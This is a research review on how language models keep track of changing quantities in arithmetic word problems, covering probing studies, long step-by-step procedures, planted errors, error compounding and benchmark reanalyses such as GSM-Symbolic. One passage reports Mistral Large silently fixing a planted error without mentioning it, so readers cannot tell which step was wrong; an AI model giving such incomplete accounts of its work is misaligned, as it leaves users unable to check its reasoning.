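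An attention head matches a "query" at the current token against "keys" at earlier tokens, and the two model families differ in how they use these. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the binding information in either the query or the keys redirected attention to the other pair, but changing it in both cancelled the effect, as expected if the head compares the two. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both still redirected attention. Oh and Demberg think the models may share a general strategy but implement it differently.

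Their result agrees with that of Tang and colleagues on the main point, which is that the models do much of the updating when they process the question rather than the event. If the same is true of quantities, the binding from "Leo had 6 stickers" stays in place after Maya's gift, and a model that looks up Leo's count will find the 6 unless something redirects or adjusts the search. A wrong answer would then be more likely to be 6 than Maya's 26 or a number that isn't in the problem.

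But applying these findings about boxes to quantities is an inference. After a swap, the right answer is already in the text, and attention only has to retrieve it. Leo's 14 isn't in the text, so the model would have to calculate it. Writing "Leo now has 14" would let later steps retrieve the new number. Tang and colleagues make the related suggestion that written steps help because they divide the tracking into shorter stretches.

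### Stages inside a real word problem

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) examined the internals of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B as it solved variants of GSM8K word problems. They found four stages in its problem solving. Part of their evidence comes from the activations just before the final answer when the model writes no steps.

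By layer 22, probe accuracy for the names in the story falls from 78% to 53%, about the level of guessing. By layer 36, the model represents which operations to perform. At layer 40, probe accuracy for the numbers to use in those operations jumps from chance to 77%. The final answer emerges after that, and probes detect it with 93% accuracy at the last layer.

Probes didn't detect the planning stage because many formulas can solve the same problem, so no single one can serve as the correct label. The researchers found it by intervening on pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They copied the activations for the whole question from the shorter problem into the longer one. Before layer 22, the copied activations had the full effect of the shorter question, but by layer 36 they had only 21% of that effect, because the model had already formed its plan from the longer question.

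Qu and Gomes then added an irrelevant clause to the problems, which lowers accuracy. They traced the resulting failures to the planning stage and corrected about half of them by changing the strength of certain attention heads. A model can therefore link every number to the right thing and still use an irrelevant number in a calculation, because its plan contains an operation for that number.

So the outdated 6 has two possible explanations. The model may retrieve Leo's old count instead of his new one, or its plan may leave out the addition of 8, so that 6 is the only count it has for him. The written solution would look the same either way. The experiments used irrelevant clauses, not outdated values, so they can't show which error is more common.

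### Small models trained on synthetic school problems

All these studies examined finished models, whose training data nobody outside the companies knows in full. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead trained small GPT-2-style transformers only on the output of iGSM, a generator of school-style problems that they built. Their main model has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters.

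A typical iGSM problem lists quantities in shuffled order, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom and the number of classrooms in each school, and asks for one quantity. Many of the quantities depend on others, and some are irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, which keeps the numbers small. The training solutions calculate only the quantities needed for the answer, each after the ones it depends on. The researchers trained one set of models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with up to 23. They trained another set on problems with up to 21 operations and tested it on problems with up to 32.

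The trained models rarely calculated anything unnecessary. To find out how, the team used probes for six properties, including whether a quantity is needed for the answer, whether the model has already calculated it, and whether it can be calculated next. They cut the text off at a chosen point, appended the name of a quantity, and trained the probe to classify that quantity. As a control, they probed a transformer with random parameters the same way, and the probes did much worse.

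At the end of the question, before the model wrote its first step, the probe for needed quantities was right 99.8% of the time on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation problems. The probes also identified which quantities depended on which, even for quantities the question didn't require. The model therefore represents much of the solution's structure before it starts writing.

Ye and colleagues then compared the probes with the models' mistakes. Before the first step, the probes could already detect some unnecessary calculations in solutions that still reached the right answer. These calculations occurred mainly when the researchers changed which quantity an existing problem asked for. Of the unneeded quantities that a model went on to calculate, the probe had correctly classified only about 16% to 49% as unneeded. The model's activations already represented the rest as needed.

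For wrong solutions, Ye and colleagues examined the first wrong quantity, just before the model wrote that step. The probe for quantities that are both needed and ready to calculate was right about 40% to 61% of the time, compared with 97.7% to 99.5% on quantities in general. In about half of the cases, the activations pointed to a quantity whose inputs weren't all available yet. This shows an error forming immediately before the step, rather than before the solution begins. The researchers later trained models on mistakes followed by corrections.

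The experiment covers only part of state tracking. Each quantity in iGSM has a single value throughout, so the study can't show how a model comes to use an outdated one, such as Leo's old 6. The difficulty in these problems is choosing what to calculate and in what order. The closest equivalent mistake in the sticker problem would be halving Leo's count before calculating it.

### How far the iGSM findings hold up

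Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained new models on iGSM and used a program to check whether each written step had correct arithmetic and used the right quantities. On problems within the training range, right answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers had invalid working. More than half of these solutions passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

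These look like state-tracking errors that happen to do no harm, and some of them may be. With only 23 possible values, two different quantities often have the same value, and the program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the number is right. Such coincidences are less common in real word problems, but they do occur. For example, misreading the sticker problem also led to 29.

Ye and colleagues had taken the absence of unnecessary steps as a sign that their models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues also question this inference. When they kept a problem but changed its question, the model still made calculations that only the original question required. Models trained on longer solutions also wrote longer ones, so a model can learn to write short solutions from its training data without planning for the question at hand. These findings weaken the behavioural evidence for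 planning, but the study didn't repeat the probes, so the probe results stand.

In a more drastic test, the researchers trained models on problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, including nearly all with up to four operations. Small models can evidently complete a few steps without writing useful working, and their written solutions need not match how they reach the answer.

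The evidence that errors are visible early is more mixed for general language models. *Physics of Language Models* studied models trained on only one type of problem. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), earlier work on general models found it harder to predict from activations whether an answer would be right in mathematics than in trivia.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reported a stronger signal on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong solution gets a higher error score than a random right one (guessing gives 0.5). After the first step of Qwen2.5 3B's solutions, a probe reached 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59. The probe's score comes from only 89 solutions, and its uncertainty range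 is 0.63 to 0.84.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct errors. They altered activations along the direction that the probe associated with errors, used the probe to choose among several attempts, and asked the model to try again when the probe flagged a solution. None of these methods helped much. When they blended in activations from correct solutions, accuracy fell, in one setting from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't cause them. The failures show that a probe can be useful for detecting errors without being useful for correcting them. The drop to zero is weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because the transplanted activations may simply have disrupted the rest of the computation.

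Later comparisons reduced the apparent advantage of probes over reading the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a text classifier eleven features of complete solutions, such as how often the model backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the text classifier reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. None of the single probes they tested was better than a rule based only on the solution's length at locating the step where a solution became unrecoverable.

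*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, on logic questions, activations 48 tokens into the reasoning predicted correctness better than a classifier based on word frequencies. Across questions, they did not beat every method that read the text, but they did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe may therefore be partly detecting the difficulty of the question, which can also be inferred from the text, rather than a particular mistake.

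### Probes for arithmetic errors

Arithmetic slips are easier to detect inside a model, because a researcher can work out the right result from just the two numbers in the equation. Sun and colleagues focused on these errors in their study of digits around a circle. Gemma 2 2B gets about 99% of three-digit additions right, so they selected a balanced set of 800 right and wrong answers. They trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result.

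One set of probes predicted the first digit that the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model's own answer was often wrong. The second set might have learned to add the two numbers. To check this, the researchers tested layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so probes that had learned to add should have been able to predict the sum there. But the correct sum became readable only much later, so the probes were probably picking up partial information about the result that the model had computed.

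If the two predicted digits differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. The team first tried several detectors on standalone sums. Some used this comparison, and others were trained directly to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The team then moved on to steps in addition-only GSM8K problems with new three-digit numbers.

| Where the detectors had to find errors | Accuracy (guessing: about 50%) |
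|---|---|
| Bare three-digit additions | Over 90%, with the best near 95% |
| Word problems with steps written as equations | 80–90% |
| The same, after training only on bare additions | About 85% |
| Word problems with freely worded steps, after training only on bare additions | 72% at best |

The third result suggests that the model represents numbers in a story much as it does in a bare sum. The drop to 72% shows how much the detectors benefit from a fixed format, in which the equals sign marks exactly where to look. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, gave similar results on bare sums and structured word problems.

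The researchers also used a detector to prompt corrections. When it flagged a step, the model received a short message that the step looked suspicious and had to redo it. Most flags were correct, with 178 on wrong steps and 22 on right ones, but even with the best wording of the message, the model corrected only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%). It left all the right ones unchanged.

These detectors test whether the result fits the numbers in the equation, not whether those numbers are the right ones, so they would miss the sticker solution's use of Leo's outdated 6. To catch that error, a probe would need to be trained on labels based on the state of the story. Tang and colleagues trained such probes for objects in boxes, but none of these studies did so for quantities that change.

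## Controlled experiments: longer procedures and planted errors

Studies of models' activations don't show how often a model loses track of a changing number or what it does afterwards. Controlled experiments investigate this by changing the text a model is given and examining its output. Some researchers lengthen a simple calculation until the model fails. Others insert a wrong number into the working and check whether the model uses it.

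### Procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues used explicit procedures instead of stories. Each procedure starts with two input numbers, S1 and S2, and adds them to get S3. Every later line combines two earlier values with one operation, and the last value is the answer. The model is given all the lines in the prompt and is asked for the value at each step, so it doesn't have to work out what to calculate.

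The researchers varied the procedures' length from 5 to 95 steps. They also varied the look-back, which is how many steps back the model must go to find a value it needs. With a maximum look-back of 1, every line combines the previous result with S2, so the model never has to choose between results. With a maximum of 7, a line can use S2 or any of the seven latest results. The inputs were whole numbers or decimals from 0 to 100, and each procedure used either one operation or a mixture of all four. The benchmark has 55,000 procedures, and the researchers tested 15 models with 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters.

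Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Among the ten models that showed intermediate values in at least half of their outputs, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Large numbers explain only part of the decline. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 60% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% on procedures of 85 to 95 steps.

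A longer look-back also lowered accuracy. For outputs with visible steps on mixed-operation procedures, accuracy was 32% with a maximum look-back of 1 and 22% with a maximum of 7. The paper's introduction gives a larger drop of 23.85 points, which these figures do not support.

Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but state-tracking errors (wrong operands, swapped operands and skipped steps) rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Wrong operands made up 15% of first errors at a look-back of 1 and between 22% and 26% at longer look-backs. Their share rose once the model had several recent results to choose from, but barely changed as the right one moved further back.

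These percentages are rough. The catch-all arithmetic category can make state-tracking errors look rarer than they are. But a longer procedure has more values that could produce the written result, so the program may mistake more arithmetic slips for wrong operands, which would make state-tracking errors look more common than they are.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that most failed runs came from mistakes in carrying values, such as putting them in the wrong places or dropping a step, and that arithmetic errors were rare. One component carried four values through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, while a separate "worker" did the arithmetic. Each run took 196 dependent steps. Which kind of error dominates therefore depends partly on how hard the arithmetic is. Panda and colleagues' procedures include long decimals and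 products with as many as 190 digits.

A solution can also look complete but be wrong. Panda and colleagues counted the step labels in each output and found that only 36.9% of outputs with the full number of steps had every step right. Some of the others merely restated the procedure, and 8.8% of all the full-length outputs gave values for fewer than half of the steps.

### Small models and missing answers

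The two smallest models and the four with 7 billion parameters gave very different results.

| Model | Correct answers | Outputs with visible values | Of those, every step right | State-tracking errors as a share of first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 3.9% | 57.5% | 12.8% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 38.6% | 100% | 30.9% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5% | 10.5% | 14.2% | Too few outputs |
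| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36.0% | Too few outputs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 19.7% | 97.5% | 19.2% | 35% |
| OpenThinker2 7B | 49.0% | 100% | 47.1% | 27% |

Model size predicted accuracy poorly. OpenThinker2 7B beat all six models with 14 to 30 billion parameters, and only the three with more than 100 billion beat it. The best of those three, gpt-oss-120b, scored 60.0%.

The scores of Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B probably reflect answer format more than calculation. The prompt required every intermediate step but also an output containing only the final answer, an ambiguity that Panda and colleagues acknowledge. In one procedure with inputs 8 and 7, Mistral 7B first gave the answer 12, then wrote five correct steps ending in 8. The scoring counts only the first answer. Olmo 3 7B answered the same problem with 42, the number in the prompt's formatting example.

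Many other failures were missing answers, the only kind of failure that no user could overlook. Outputs without a usable answer made up 28.8% of incorrect results at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95. Combined with the average scores, this means that about 11% of all attempts at 5 steps and 34% at 95 produced no usable answer. Among the attempts that did produce one, accuracy still fell from roughly 71% to 31%, so missing answers are far from the whole explanation for the decline.

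### Testing the compounding formula

Under the p^n formula, a score of 63% at 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy p of about 91%. At that accuracy, the models would succeed at 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts, but they succeeded once in five. A score of 20% at 95 steps implies a p of 98.3%, which would predict 92% at 5 steps instead of 63%.

Averaging over models with different accuracies can produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of the attempts come from models with a per-step accuracy of 99% and half from models with 79%. At 5 steps, the two halves score 95% and 31%, for an average of 63%. At 95 steps, they score 38% and almost 0%, for an average of 19%. The average departs from the formula even though each half follows it exactly, because nearly all the successes at 95 steps come from the stronger models.

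The real data combine results from models whose overall scores range from 1.5% to 60.0%. They also combine easy and hard operations, with accuracy 34.74 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

Failures unrelated to length would have a similar effect. If a third of attempts failed regardless of length, for instance because the model answered before calculating, a per-step accuracy of 98.7% would fit both averages about equally well. Two averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

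Some procedures also require fewer calculations than they have steps. When a procedure only adds and has a look-back of 1, it adds S2 repeatedly. For inputs x and y, the result after 95 steps is x + 95y, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Panda and colleagues did not test whether models used this shortcut, but gpt-oss-120b often answered without writing any steps.

With a longer look-back, some steps don't affect the answer, so errors in them are harmless. When the maximum look-back is 2, each line normally uses two of three available values, so later lines don't use about one result in nine. For seven of the ten models that showed their steps, 12% to 20% of outputs had the right answer despite an incorrect step. Some of those steps may have failed the check only because they were rounded too coarsely.

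The step counts fit the formula better than the final answers do. With a constant p, the expected share of steps before the first error is

p(1 − p^n) / (n(1 − p)).

A p of 96.1% gives the observed 89% at 5 steps and predicts 25% at 95, close to the observed 28%. But this measure also averages over different models, and agreement at two lengths is weak evidence that p is constant. With the same p, only about 2% of 95-step solutions would be free of errors. To test the formula properly, researchers would have to fit it to one model and one type of procedure at a time, and count only steps that affect the answer.

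### Planting a wrong sum

Lengthening a procedure shows how often errors occur, but planting an error gives researchers more control over where they occur. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K problems with the first few steps of each solution and had the models finish the rest. Each model saw both a correct and a corrupted version of these steps. The researchers tested each of five kinds of corruption on 100 problems.

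In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend, and then gives half of his buttons away. The corrupted solution adds 42 and 14 to get 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from that error, halved 54 and answered 27. Every step it added was valid arithmetic. When given the correct start, it answered 28.

A wrong sum like this did the most damage of the five corruptions, particularly to small models.

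| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after a wrong sum | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | −29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | −25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 |

The paper's summary describes this as a 50–60% loss of accuracy in small models, but that range is in percentage points and applies only to the models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The relative loss was larger, with Ministral 3B losing almost three quarters of its correct answers. The two open models with 8 billion parameters lost about 30 to 35 points.

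Stronger models often recalculated the faulty step. When a corrupted solution contained 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the error a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution, then used 33 without mentioning the error, so a reader would not learn which step had been wrong.

The other corruptions had smaller effects on average. Changing the unit of a correct value, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 20 points and Ministral 3B's by 33. Some questions don't specify a unit, though, so the scoring may have rejected acceptable answers. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 17 points. Leaving out steps lowered Ministral 3B's by 15, and redundant remarks made little difference to most models. With only 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

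All the planted errors were arithmetic mistakes, some of them obvious, such as 9 × 4 = 15. A model can detect such an error by redoing the calculation, but that would not reveal that a calculation used Leo's outdated 6. Small models might therefore continue from a planted state-tracking error even more often, but the study did not include one.

### When the model's own record is wrong

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, came closer to planting a state-tracking error. Qwen3 8B received 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far and a few other items, such as the sum of two numbers. The running count appeared only in its own earlier replies. It never miscounted in 20 runs.

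In a follow-up experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's replies, about 100 records in, to 10 more than the true value. All 20 runs continued from the false count, and none had returned to the true one 20 steps later. The later replies contained no visible mistake, because each count still followed from the previous one, as 112 follows 111. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

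Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. With a block of it before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, while its error rate on the separate sums did not measurably rise. This suggests that irrelevant details in a problem could disturb a remembered quantity more than the arithmetic, but Serval ran this test on only one small model.

One wrong value can spoil many later steps. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) used a task in which later sums depend on earlier results. Accuracy was 16%, but would have been 36% if errors had not spread. In one 64-step run, 19 steps failed because a required value was missing, 26 failed because they inherited a wrong result, and none failed because of an independent miscalculation.

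### Whether errors cause new errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model that has already made mistakes is more likely to make new ones, as distinct from carrying the old ones forward. The prompt gives a list of words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds that word's value to a running total, and replies with the new total without showing any working.

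All but the two smallest models, both with 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The models could look up values and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did each task on its own, but their accuracy declined when they also had to keep track of the total.

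To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

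Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a related effect in small models that act as agents, sending commands to other software. After a command failed, the models wrote exactly the same command again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. According to the study, they did so mainly because the command was already in the text, and the error message did little to counteract this.

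Other work supports a link between earlier and later errors, though some of the evidence is observational. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured a state-tracking error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Part of this difference could arise because hard problems cause errors both early and late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about several studies of agents. Experiments that directly change the history avoid this problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) did this with long answers on another kind of task and also found separate effects of earlier errors and of length.

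These results mean that steps after an error are less reliable than the model's usual accuracy suggests, even when the error doesn't otherwise affect them. The results don't explain why the first error occurs.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Keeping only the latest turns in the text helped, but this works only if the latest total contains everything the model needs. In a word problem, dropping earlier turns could remove a quantity needed later. Asking the model to check its earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up space and sometimes introduced new mistakes. Ordinary models remained vulnerable to earlier errors when they wrote out a chain of thought, but reasoning versions of Qwen3 had stable accuracy at turn 100 even after a history in which every total was wrong.

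### Training models to correct mistakes

Writers usually delete their mistakes, so most text contains few examples of a mistake followed immediately by its correction. In a sequel to their study of iGSM problems, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding such examples to the training data would help.

Their program inserted mistakes into correct solutions. Before a step, it sometimes named a quantity that the solver could not yet calculate, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. In the most extreme version, there was a 50% chance of a mistake each time a step began. The team compared models trained on these solutions with models trained on the same amount of text without mistakes. Because the mistakes and corrections made solutions longer, the text with mistakes covered fewer problems.

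On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to about 94%. With a 20% chance of a mistake in the training data, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they hadn't learned to make mistakes all the time. Excluding the mistaken words from what the model learned to predict made little difference to accuracy.

Detecting errors and trying again was much less effective. The researchers took a model trained on flawless solutions and had it rewrite any step that a probe flagged as premature. This raised accuracy on the same problems only from 78% to about 80%. The probe was 99% accurate overall but far less reliable on real mistakes, and a new attempt produces a better step only by chance.

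If a model had first learned only from flawless solutions, further training that adjusted only a small number of parameters did not teach it to correct mistakes. Retraining all its parameters did, but took about as much computation as training it on corrections from the start. Fake mistakes made by simply inserting a random later step worked nearly as well as more sophisticated ones.

These experiments cover only one kind of mistake, starting a calculation too early, so they do not show whether the same training would help a model notice that it has used an outdated number.

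### How reasoning models recover

Newer reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, or by imitating models trained that way. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether nine of these models recover when their reasoning is disrupted. The main set contained 600 competition problems that every model could solve. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at one of five points and inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, irrelevant text or another change. The model then made eight attempts to finish from there, and the main measure was whether most succeeded.

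Most models nearly always recovered. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. When the disruption came 30% of the way through, it recovered in most of its attempts on 65% of problems, compared with 94% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99% for one with 32 billion. When the smallest model started from the largest model's working, its score rose only to 67%, so the quality of its own earlier steps was not its main limitation.

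After a disruption, models often expressed doubt with words such as "wait". Rewriting the chain of thought in a more confident style, with the same content, reduced these expressions and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The doubt seems to help, but adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved the success measure by less than one percentage point on logic problems. Adding it after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought helped much more, by about 20 points when the disruption came early.

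In *Fragile Thoughts*, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points after a single wrong sum. The two studies used different models and different methods. Aravindan and Kejriwal placed someone else's partial solution in the prompt, which a model may treat as an instruction to build on it. Von Recum and colleagues altered the model's own chain of thought on problems it had already shown it could solve.

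Recovery from a planted error may also be easier than recovery from a natural one. A different model wrote the wrong steps, so they may have stood out. In one example, the tested model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step by the other model. A model's own mistakes may stand out less, because they are steps it was likely enough to generate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting.

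### From lists of steps to stories

A list of steps removes much of what makes a word problem difficult. The sticker problem could be written as one of Panda and colleagues' procedures, with a few fixed numbers added:

> S1 = 24, S2 = 6
> S3 = S1 ÷ 3
> S4 = S1 − S3
> S5 = S2 + S3
> S6 = S4 + 10
> S7 = S5 ÷ 2
> S8 = S6 + S7

Leo's old and new counts now have different names, S2 and S5, and the line for his gift uses S5, so the list already specifies halving 14 instead of 6. A model can still pick the wrong value or miscalculate, but it can't overlook the need to update Leo's count, because the list includes that step. Nothing goes out of date either, because every name keeps its first value. The wrong-operand errors in this benchmark are therefore failures to find the right label, which is only one way of losing track of a quantity in a story.

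The running total and the record count do change, but each task has only one quantity, and it isn't tied to a person, so neither task could show a model confusing Maya's stickers with Leo's. Aravindan and Kejriwal used real word problems, but because they planted the errors in the sums, their results show how models respond to an error rather than how often models would make it themselves.

Names and events can help keep quantities apart, so stories may not be harder than lists in every respect. People also lose track as stories become more complex. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), human accuracy on one task fell from 87% for the simplest narratives to 65% for the most complex. Presenting the same calculations as a list and as a story could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the number of steps.

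## Benchmark experiments: reworded, chained and repeated problems

A GSM8K score comes from asking each question once, in one wording. Researchers have tried three ways to learn more from the same kind of word problem. They change the names and numbers to see whether a model can solve the problem or only its familiar version. They join two problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first, which tests whether the model can carry a result forward. They also ask the same question several times, because a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again.

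### Fifty versions of one problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template keeps a problem's wording but replaces its names and numbers with variables, and sets conditions that keep the story sensible, such as one number dividing evenly by another. The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every problem in each set. They tested 25 models.

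Scores varied across the 50 sets, even though every variant of a problem takes the same steps and a model that has learned the method should do about equally well on all of them. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the variants, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data.

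The spread alone is weak evidence. If a solver had a 79% chance of getting any question right, which is close to Gemma 2 9B's average, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points by chance. The gap would be somewhat smaller if some problems were much harder than others. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 12 points.

Models were less accurate on the variants than on the originals. Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They proposed that current models don't do this, and instead reproduce solution steps that resemble ones in their training data.

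### Could the drop be chance?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models. All 20 were open and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nineteen were less accurate on the variants, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20.

Testing whether such a drop could be due to chance is difficult because the 5,000 variants aren't independent. A model that can't solve one problem about percentages will probably miss most of that problem's 50 variants too. There are also only 100 original questions to compare them with.

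A mixed-effects model is a statistical method for data that come in groups like this. It gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates one shift that all the variants share. In symbols,

log(odds of a right answer) = a + u + b × v,

where a is the model's overall level, u is the difficulty of the template, and v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The number of interest is b. For Microsoft's phi-2, the estimate of b meant that a variant had 0.23 times the odds of its original. If phi-2 had an even chance of solving some original problem, it would have about a 19% chance of solving a variant of it. To find out how certain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation again each time.

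The shift was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. By the usual standard, this means a shift that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the variants were no harder than the originals. Twenty such tests produce one false positive on average even when there is no real difference. After a correction for this, only phi-2's shift remained significant, with a drop from 60.0% to 39.7%.

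The other models may have lost accuracy too, because with so few original questions the test can easily miss a drop of several points. Even the 7.1-point drop for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy moved in the same direction for 19 of the 20 models, which would happen about once in 50,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely and the models' results were independent. The results aren't independent, though, because all the models answered the same questions. If the variants are slightly harder than the originals, nearly every model will do worse on them.

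They may be harder because they contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets and found a clear shift toward larger numbers. They then scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. The sticker problem, with 24, 10 and 6, scores about 3.2. With 240, 100 and 60 it would score about 6.2, so each extra digit adds about 1 to the score.

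When they added this score to the equation, the shift was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models. The larger numbers convincingly explain the shift for some of these models. Phi-3.5-mini's odds on a variant rose from 0.33 to 0.59 times those on the original, where 1 means no change. For gemma-2b, the smallest of the eight, they rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Its result was already near the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make it non-significant.

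The re-evaluation therefore undermines the general claim without fully settling what happened in each model. Arithmetic errors on longer numbers are weak evidence about whether a model can reason. Results also differed between the two studies. Llama 3 8B barely declined in the original study but lost about 7 points in the rerun, and one model's accuracy on the original 100 problems differed by 22 points. Długosz and colleagues suspect that developers changed some of the model files in between.

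### Fragile binding or weak arithmetic

To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other prompts, each with eight solved examples whose format the model was supposed to imitate. One prompt only reworded the solutions. Another divided them into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution", so that the model would list every quantity and what it belonged to before calculating. With the two code prompts, the model wrote a short Python program and a computer did the arithmetic. One of the code prompts also used the same three sections.

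The list of quantities should help a model that has trouble tracking who or what each quantity belongs to, and the code should help a model that has trouble with arithmetic. Two models seemed to fit these patterns.

| Prompt | gemma-2b: originals | gemma-2b: variants | phi-2: originals | phi-2: variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GSM8K examples | 19.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Reworded | 21.0% | 10.9% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
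| Quantities listed first | 12.0% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Simple code | 14.0% | 13.4% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Code with quantities listed first | 16.0% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 63.8% |

The researchers attributed gemma-2b's drop in accuracy to fragile binding, because the drop disappeared once the model listed the quantities. The table only modestly supports this. Listing the quantities raised accuracy on the variants by 3.6 points compared with the reworded prompt, but lowered it on the originals by 9, so the gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the originals. The model also gets so few problems right that a handful of answers can change the result.

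The evidence of weak arithmetic is stronger for phi-2. Its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when a computer did the calculations. But the sizes of the numbers in the question explain only a little of its original drop in accuracy, and phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the standard prompt.

Among the other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did significantly worse on the variants only with the standard prompt, which Długosz and colleagues attribute to patterns learned in training. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when asked to follow an unfamiliar format, and its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% or less with the two prompts that used ordinary language. The researchers treat all these explanations as hypotheses because they are based only on the models' answers.

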